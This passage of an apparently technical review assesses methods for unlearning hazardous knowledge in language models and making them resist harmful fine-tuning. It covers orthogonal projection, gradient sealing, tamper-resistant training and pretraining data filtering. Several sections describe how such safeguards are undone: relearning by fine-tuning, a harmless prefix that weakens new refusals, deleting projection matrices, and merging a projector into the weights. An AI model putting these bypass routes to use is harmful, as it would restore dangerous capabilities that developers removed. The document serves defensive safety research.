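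ZeroUnlearn-GD, a variant for larger forget sets, confines the edit to the null space of 100,000 general-knowledge inputs. With 1,000 facts from the MCF benchmark, it cut the average probability that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gave the original answer from 22.1 per cent to zero. On the ZsRE benchmark, the probability fell only from 33.8 to 25.3 per cent. The score for neighbouring facts in MCF fell from 20.6 to 12.4, so protecting general-knowledge inputs did not protect closely related facts.

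Lin and colleagues did not test relearning either. As evidence for deep removal, they present a plot showing that the edit moved the layer's outputs for the forgotten facts well away from their original positions. The plot does not show how much training it would take to move them back.

### Whether protecting related knowledge leaves room to unlearn

If dangerous virology shares most of its directions with legitimate virology, protecting the legitimate part might leave no usable directions for unlearning. Ronchetti (2026) investigates this in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, using 2,595 pairs of questions. Each pair matches a hazardous question with a benign one on the same subject, such as how to exploit a software flaw and how to check that a patch has fixed it.

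Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning (OBU) runs 2,076 of the benign questions through the model and records the inputs to the chosen layers. It protects the directions that hold 95 per cent of the inputs' energy. It then uses gradient ascent on 800 passages about hacking to train a LoRA adapter that does not act on input components in those directions.

A small set of benign questions leaves most directions free for unlearning edits, but a larger set takes up more of them. OBU edits the attention outputs in the last quarter of the network, where 100 benign questions took up 8 per cent of the directions. In the main signal that passes between layers, the share rose from 4 per cent with 10 questions to 16 per cent with 100 and 27 per cent with 500. With 500 questions and a threshold of 99 per cent, it was 59 per cent. The unlearning experiments used four times as many questions as that, so their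 projectors probably covered well over 8 per cent. The counts also don't measure how much of a hazardous question's energy lies in the free directions.

The effect of the unlearning itself is a better test. The table shows scores before and after OBU at the 95 per cent threshold. The hazardous requests are the 519 that Ronchetti held back from training.

| Model | Hazardous requests answered (%) | WMDP cybersecurity accuracy (%) | MMLU accuracy (%) |
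|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5 → 3.9 | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 30.6 → 23.3 | 41.1 → 40.6 | 57.1 → 56.3 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8 → 99.6 | 42.7 → 42.1 | 58.0 → 58.2 |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0 → 66.9 | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 |

The method made Qwen refuse far more often, but the results do not show that it can remove hazardous knowledge without also removing general knowledge. Three models kept nearly all their hazardous knowledge. Granite lost about 10 points on the hazardous questions and 20 on general ones. Raising Granite's threshold to 99 per cent restored about half of both losses, which suggests that the two kinds of knowledge depended on many of the same directions. Ronchetti accepts that the method mainly steers models towards refusing and does not erase the facts. SmolLM3 hardly ever refused, either before or after gradient ascent.

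After OBU, all four models still answered more than 99 per cent of the unseen benign questions. This measure counts any attempt at an answer, right or wrong, so a model can score well even after losing knowledge. Granite, for example, scored 99.8 per cent despite losing 20 points on MMLU.

The new refusals were also easy to weaken. In a separate test on Qwen, OBU cut the share of hazardous requests that succeeded from 17.9 to 1.5 per cent. Placing a single harmless question and answer before each request raised the share to 15.8 per cent, with no further training. The same prefix raised the original model's share to 37.4 per cent, so OBU still helped. But the unlearned model kept much of its ability to answer hazardous requests.

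### Constraining the updates that follow

Later unlearning can restore what earlier unlearning removed. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*, used gradient ascent to make Llama-2-7B unlearn school biology, which cut its accuracy on biology questions from 64.0 to 36.3 per cent. Unlearning chemistry then raised biology accuracy to 41.1 per cent, and unlearning physics raised it to 44.7 per cent. In most layers the gradients for successive subjects pointed in partly opposite directions, so each new deletion partly reversed an earlier one.

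*Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (Belieni, Erthal and colleagues, 2026) applies GPM to this problem. After each deletion, Continual Orthogonal Projection (COP) runs the forget set through the newly unlearned model and adds the main directions of each layer's inputs to the protected subspace. It then projects every later update away from that subspace, using the projector needed in the two-weight example. COP has to record the inputs after unlearning because unlearning may change the inputs to later layers.

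COP also projects the gradient from the retain set, since training on retained text could restore forgotten content. This is meant to keep the forget loss of each earlier request close to the value it had reached, because a change in one direction would undo the deletion and a further change in the other would damage the model for no benefit.

Belieni and colleagues prove that if a forgotten example's inputs to every layer lie in the protected subspace, the output for that example stays exactly the same after any number of later updates of any size. As with other projectors, biases, normalisation gains and token embeddings must stay frozen, and with Adam, the projector must act on the optimiser's final update. The guarantee holds for any later training objective, so in principle it covers ordinary fine-tuning and even fine-tuning on the forgotten answers. However, someone who controls the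 training could leave the projector out, which is the threat that gradient sealing tries to address.

In practice, COP discards the weakest directions and limits how many it adds per request, so some change gets through and can build up over time. The guarantee doesn't cover rephrased versions of the forgotten questions. On TOFU and on RWKU, a benchmark of real-world knowledge, COP preserved more of the model's general usefulness than the same unlearning methods without it, and did not weaken forgetting. These results come from a series of deletion requests, which is a milder test than relearning because the later requests don't train the model on the answers it has forgotten.

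The method of Wu and colleagues, MRP, places its projectors inside the model instead of applying them to updates. After selected layers, it multiplies the network's internal signal by

P = I − QᵀQ,

where the rows of Q are directions that carry the forgotten subject. If Q is (0, 1), the signal (3, 4) becomes (3, 0) every time the model runs. To choose the starting directions, MRP takes signals from 200 examples of the subject, removes whatever they share with 200 retained examples and keeps the strongest directions that remain. It then trains Q to raise the loss on the forget set and lower it on the retain set. Each request adds two directions to Q, so new deletions do not reopen old ones.

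Wu and colleagues scored each method by its retained performance minus its remaining performance on the forgotten subjects, so a perfect score is about 1. After unlearning four subjects in turn, MRP scored 0.905, compared with 0.785 for the best competing method, 0.387 for gradient ascent and 0.104 for RMU. But MRP does not restrict how the rest of the network changes. If further training caused an earlier layer to put the forgotten information in the first number of the signal instead of the second, the projector would not remove it.

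*FG-OrIU* (Feng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) addresses successive deletions of classes from image models. The method freezes a pretrained model and trains LoRA adapters. In each layer it finds a forgetting subspace, which holds the main directions of the classes to remove, and a retained subspace for the other classes. Penalties push the signals for unwanted classes out of the forgetting subspace and keep the signals for the other classes inside the retained one. A rule for the gradient is meant to stop later updates from reintroducing forgotten classes.

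That rule is almost the reverse of COP's. It keeps the part of the gradient inside the forgetting subspace and removes the part outside it. The forgetting subspace grows with each round, so later updates can still move along the directions of classes forgotten earlier. Suppose the first round removes a class with the signal (1, 0) and the second removes one with the signal (0, 1). The forgetting subspace now covers both directions, so the second round can alter the weight that the first round depended on, which COP would prevent.

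The published formula has a further problem. With P<sub>f</sub> and P<sub>r</sub> as the matrices that keep only the forgetting and retained components, it replaces the gradient g with

g − g(I − P<sub>f</sub>) − gP<sub>r</sub>.

If the forgetting direction is (1, 0) and the retained direction is (0, 1), the formula turns the gradient (0.5, 0.5) into (0.5, −0.5). The component along the retained direction should become 0, but the formula reverses its sign. The accompanying text describes applying the two corrections one after the other, which would give (0.5, 0).

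Feng and colleagues removed 20 classes in each of four rounds from two models. One was trained to recognise the faces of 100 people (CASIA-Face100). The other was trained on a much larger photograph collection, ImageNet-21K, and tested on the 100 kinds of object in ImageNet-100. After the last round, both models had 0.00 per cent accuracy on the classes removed in the first three rounds. Accuracy on the remaining classes was 80.5 per cent for the face model and 92.1 per cent for the object model, compared with 74.5 and 92.8 per cent for the original models. A rival method, GS-LoRA++, kept accuracy on the old classes nearly as low, at 0.00 and 0.07 per cent.

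When Feng and colleagues dropped the part of the gradient rule meant to prevent reintroduction, accuracy on the first 20 faces was still only 0.82 per cent after the second round. The rounds did little to reverse the earlier deletions even without this protection, so the low scores are weak evidence that the rule prevents relearning.

### Attempts to restore forgotten material

Three of these methods were tested against direct attempts to recover what had been unlearned. The tests used different models, data and kinds of training, so only methods within the same test can be compared.

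| Test | Training after unlearning | Method | Accuracy on forgotten material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, Qwen3.5-4B | 100 steps on 200 unseen hacking passages | OBU | 48.2%, with no rise |
| | | LoRA without the projector | 47.3%, rising to 49.8% |
| How genes produce traits | Five passes over questions on heredity and classification | MRP | 38.3% afterwards |
| | | Best rival | 50.6% afterwards |
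| Faces, CASIA-Face100 | A new final layer, trained on all classes | FG-OrIU | No meaningful recovery |
| | | Earlier methods | 15–70% of the original accuracy |

In Ronchetti's test, fine-tuning had very little knowledge to restore. The original model scored 49.4 per cent, and OBU had lowered that by 1.2 points, equivalent to about 24 of the 1,987 questions. The adapter without the projector had lowered it by 2.1 points, and fine-tuning then raised the score slightly above the original. OBU's score stayed flat, which could mean that its forgetting is durable, but the paper does not specify whether the projector stayed on during fine-tuning. If so, the projector would have restricted relearning too, and an attacker could switch it off. Ronchetti acknowledges the narrow margin and recommends longer training that updates all the weights.

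MRP's 12-point lead is more substantial, and the rival methods faced the same attack. But the attacker trained on neighbouring biology topics, not on the forgotten questions, so the test is closer to accidental relearning than to direct relearning. The defence also depends on the projection matrices staying in the model. Because MRP leaves the original weights unchanged, deleting the matrices would restore the knowledge without any training.

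Feng and colleagues call FG-OrIU's forgetting irreversible. They base this on the test with the new final layer and on an attempt to reconstruct pictures from the model's last internal signals. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the reconstructions scored 0.01 or 0.02, compared with 0.34 to 0.75 for other unlearning methods and at least 0.93 for the original model. The two tests are good evidence that FG-OrIU removes information from the signals that reach the final layer, while the other methods only weaken that information.

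However, both tests freeze the layers that produce those signals, whereas ordinary fine-tuning can change them. Suppose the signal for a forgotten face is w × 1 and the final layer multiplies it by h. If unlearning has set w to 0, the output is 0 whatever h a new final layer uses. But if h is 1 and fine-tuning can change w, training towards an output of 1 at a learning rate of 0.1 raises w to 0.1 after one step and to 0.99 after 44.

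## When the fine-tuner controls the training procedure

Gradient projection changes the training procedure by replacing the update −η∇L with −η∇L P. The projector P is not stored in the resulting weights, so whoever trains the model next can use the ordinary update, which leaves the suppression unprotected.

Someone who has the model files can also bypass GuardSpace, even though its projector P is part of the model. The model computes (W′ + BAP)x, so they can add W′ and BAP into a single matrix and train it without restriction.

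| Setting | Who holds the projector | What it must anticipate | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer fine-tunes its own model | The developer | Data the developer chose and can inspect | Forbidden prompts unlike the sample, drift, optimiser errors, too little room for learning |
| A company sells fine-tuning as a service | The company | Any data a customer uploads | All of these, plus customers who look for unprotected directions |
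| A developer publishes the weights | Nobody | Any data, optimiser and length of training | The user leaves the projector out |

A developer fine-tuning its own model has the easiest task. Before training, it can measure how much of the new data's energy lies in the protected directions. Afterwards, it can test whether the model still refuses what it should and discard the run if it doesn't.

A customer of a fine-tuning service controls the data but not the optimiser. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *TamperBench* that customers can craft data that passes a moderation filter and still teaches harmful behaviour. A projector has an advantage over a filter here because it limits what every example can change, so it doesn't need to recognise the harmful ones. But it protects only the directions in its sample, and a customer can keep trying disguised requests until some fall outside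 those directions. The company still has other controls. Shah and colleagues list monitoring for misuse and restricting dangerous capabilities to vetted users.

A developer who publishes a model's weights no longer controls how it is fine-tuned. Hossain and colleagues sort defences by whether they act before release, during fine-tuning or after it, and point out that the last two kinds require central control of the fine-tuning. Gradient projection acts during fine-tuning, so it can't protect an open-weight model or a closed model whose weights have been stolen.

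### Sealing the gradient's path

Gradient-Sealed Unlearning (GSU), which Li and colleagues introduced in September 2026, tries to build resistance to relearning into the weights by altering the units that a model would use to learn the forbidden material.

The feed-forward layers of Llama and Qwen models contain thousands of gates. Each gate multiplies its input h by a row of weights w to get a number u, then applies an activation function called SiLU:

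φ(u) = u / (1 + e<sup>−u</sup>).

The result scales another signal in the layer. During training, the gradient for w is

c φ′(u) h,

where φ′(u) is the slope of the activation function at u and c collects the factors from the rest of the network. The slope is 0.5 at u = 0. Its size falls to about 0.05 at u = −4 and 0.001 at u = −9, so a gate with a very negative u for some input learns almost nothing from that input.

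GSU begins with a trial run. It briefly fine-tunes a disposable copy of the model on examples from the forbidden subject, and selects the gates where u rose most, since the learning evidently used them. In the detailed analyses, it selected 5 per cent of the gates in two or four layers. The developer then discards the copy, returns to the original weights and trains them to make the forbidden answers less likely while keeping performance on a retain set. An added "seal loss" pushes the selected gates below a threshold τ on forbidden examples. It is the average of

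max(0, u − τ)²,

with τ set to −4 or −9 in the detailed analyses.

A sealed gate resembles a null-space constraint. The gradient for a linear layer's weights is δxᵀ, where x is the input and δ is the error signal. A projector removes the forbidden part of x, while a sealed gate makes δ nearly zero. Either way, a forbidden example produces almost no update where the protection acts.

A projector also filters updates from harmless examples, so they cannot move the weights along a forbidden input. A sealed gate doesn't filter them, so training on harmless examples can reopen it. Suppose a forbidden input and a harmless input both have length 1 and a cosine of 0.8 between them, with u at −4 for the forbidden input. If ordinary training moves w by 5 along the harmless input, u for the forbidden input rises to 0. The slope is then back at 0.5, so the gate can learn forbidden material again. Sealing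 also leaves the other gates and the attention layers open.

Adam weakens the seal further. With plain gradient descent, a slope ten times smaller makes a step's effect on the gate's output a hundred times smaller, because the slope scales both the gradient and the effect of the weight change on the output. Adam scales up updates when gradients are consistently small, which can cancel the reduction in the gradient and leave the step's effect only ten times smaller.

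The measured change in Qwen3.5-2B was much smaller than intended. On the attacker's questions, the average size of the slope at the selected gates fell from 0.400 to 0.308, and only about 3 per cent of the readings were below −4. Ten passes of fine-tuning on those questions raised the average size to 0.374.

### What gradient sealing withstood

Li and colleagues tested GSU on models that had never trained on 20 of TOFU's invented authors. The attacker fine-tuned all the weights on 200 questions about those authors, for up to ten passes or 130 steps. The defender had either the same 200 questions or 200 different questions about the same authors.

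They compared GSU with eight methods. Five were ordinary unlearning methods, including NPO and RMU. The other three are designed to resist relearning. RepNoise turns the internal signals for harmful text into noise, ILU trains for stability under later fine-tuning, and NPO+SAM adds a search for flat solutions to NPO. The table gives the percentage extraction strength after five passes, where lower is better. "Best rival" is whichever of the eight scored lowest.

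| Model | No defence | Different questions, best rival | Different questions, GSU | Same questions, best rival | Same questions, GSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.3 | 12.9 | 12.4 | 8.2 | 8.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.4 | 19.4 | 19.9 | 8.6 | 9.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6 | 18.8 | 18.0 | 7.3 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 6.7 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 26.4 | 22.8 | 21.8 | 8.1 | 9.3 |
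| Qwen3.5-9B | 90.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 48.1 | 45.1 |

GSU did best in five of the six models when the defender's questions differed from the attacker's, which is the realistic case. But the margins are small, each result comes from one run, and in two models GSU was no better than no defence. The 9-billion-weight model is the most informative because it is the only one that learned most of the answers from the attack. Its learning rate was ten times that of the 2-billion-weight model, which learned little even without a defence. Against this stronger attack, no method helped unless the defender had the attacker's questions. Even then, the GSU model reached 96 per cent at some point in the ten passes while staying generally useful.

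The WMDP experiment tested whether fine-tuning would restore hazardous knowledge to zephyr-7b-beta after unlearning. The attacker trained for 150 steps, or about 1.2 million tokens, on documents the defender had not used. After 125 steps, accuracy on the biology questions was 34.1 per cent with GSU, 34.8 with RMU and 65.4 with no defence. On cybersecurity it was 30.2 with GSU, 31.1 with NPO and 43.8 with no defence. GSU's lead over RMU in biology was about nine questions out of 1,273.

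Fine-tuning undid RMU in several of the studies described earlier, so RMU's good result here suggests that the attack was mild. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about 250 times as many tokens, at five times the learning rate.

The seal itself added little. On Qwen3.5-2B, extraction strength started at 3.4 per cent with the full method and 4.6 per cent without the seal loss. After ten passes it had risen to 5.4 and 5.8 per cent respectively, a larger increase with the seal. Li and colleagues accept that these results do not show slower learning. They also say that GSU depends on the defender's examples using the same pathways as the attacker's, and that they did not test unrestricted retraining.

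GSU did pass the plasticity test, as three sealed models learned economics almost as well as undefended ones. The one that was then attacked, Qwen3.5-2B, kept some protection. Its extraction strength reached 5.1 per cent, compared with 6.5 per cent for the undefended model.

### Training against simulated attacks

In tamper-resistant training, the developer looks for weights from which harmful fine-tuning makes little progress. The developer repeatedly simulates an attack, measures how far the unwanted behaviour has returned, and adjusts the weights so that the same attack would achieve less. The best-known example, TAR, held up best in the comparison by Che and colleagues but damaged the model's fluency. The method may fail against a real attacker who trains differently from the simulation.

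Hossain and colleagues tested this by searching over 40 configurations of each attack. They counted a configuration only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. A grader then scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where 1 is most harmful. All 21 models, including five with published defences, scored above 0.74 under the worst attack.

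On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12. But it also cut accuracy on MMLU-Pro from about 45 to 18 per cent before any attack, partly because the model stopped following the answer format. Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences themselves to three 8-billion-parameter models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's capabilities.

Hossain and colleagues also tested two of these defences, Booster and a version of TAR, against a weak attack of at most 64 steps with 2 per cent harmful data. With settings tuned for this attack, Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07, and the TAR version reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's from 0.39 to 0.22. Such an attack is more like a careless customer's use of a fine-tuning service than like attacks on an open-weight model. Differences in attack strength may help explain why published claims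 vary so much. According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, papers on these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers find that the best last only several hundred.

There may be a limit to how well any such method can work. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) presents impossibility results for open-weight safeguards and suggests that cryptographic methods or changes to a model's architecture are more promising.

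### Leaving the material out of pretraining

Filtering the pretraining data leaves no hidden knowledge for fine-tuning to restore. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, the most of any language model in these studies. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the training computation.

Later work gives much lower figures. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed the documents with the most medical content from a collection of web text, up to a fifth of its tokens, and trained models from scratch on the rest. In some runs they also suppressed the subject during pretraining by taking one gradient-ascent step on removed documents after every 50 ordinary steps. They then measured how many million tokens of medical papers each model had to be trained on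 to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model did.

| Method | 113M weights | 224M | 521M | 1,030M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

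In the largest model, relearning took 20 times as many tokens after suppression during pretraining as after filtering alone, and this advantage grew with model size. But relearning still took only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01 per cent of the number used to pretrain that model, and fine-tuning undid every method.

The gap between 0.10 million tokens and 300 million is probably due largely to the different measures used. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their model could answer questions. Their model was also nearly seven times as large.

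Glarou and Jaggi found another case of suppression that looks deeper than it is. When the ascent steps shared the optimiser's running averages with ordinary training, the finished model seemed to have far less medical knowledge, but nearly all of the difference disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning.

The effects of filtering have also failed to last in protein models, which predict sequences of amino acids. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion weights. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely affected their performance on others. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored average performance within 1.4 billion tokens at every model size. Larger models needed more tokens,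 but the computing cost less than $80 even for the largest.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests, which a model can show without knowing any particular fact. A developer who wants to preserve refusals in an open-weight model therefore cannot rely on filtering.

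### What a higher relearning cost is worth

A delay may be enough to prevent accidental restoration, because ordinary training often ends before the behaviour returns. A fine-tuning service can use a delay to almost prevent deliberate restoration too, because it decides when training stops. In the earlier one-layer example, a projector that let through 1 per cent of a prompt's energy delayed the forbidden answer until about step 4,600. If the service fixes the learning rate and ends the job after 100 steps, the output moves only a tenth of the way to that answer. The service would also have to stop customers from resubmitting the fine-tuned model for another 100 steps.

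Nobody can impose such a limit on published weights. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the computing power, code and skill to run thousands. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a single run of the attack on those filtered models would cost about 50 dollars of computing if the attacker already had suitable data. Relearning only has to succeed once, because one person can publish the retrained weights for everyone else.

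Data may be harder for a fine-tuner to obtain than computing power. The WMDP data sets and tests cost more than 200,000 dollars to make, and O'Brien and colleagues expect dangerous material to be harder to assemble than this fairly harmless substitute. This difficulty favours filtering over methods that hide knowledge, because related or even harmless text can bring hidden knowledge back. But the data is much easier to obtain where it is public, as most of the relevant protein sequences are.

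Making a capability more expensive to restore can also hinder attackers more than developers. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that a developer could train filtered-out material back into a model reasonably efficiently, while an adversary would still find this quite expensive. A developer could therefore publish the filtered model and keep a more capable version for vetted users.

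Maiwald and colleagues conclude that it may be necessary to control access to the models or to the data that would restore the capability. Their results give some support to controlling the data, because the models needed sequences from a virus family to predict that family well and did not readily generalise from other families.
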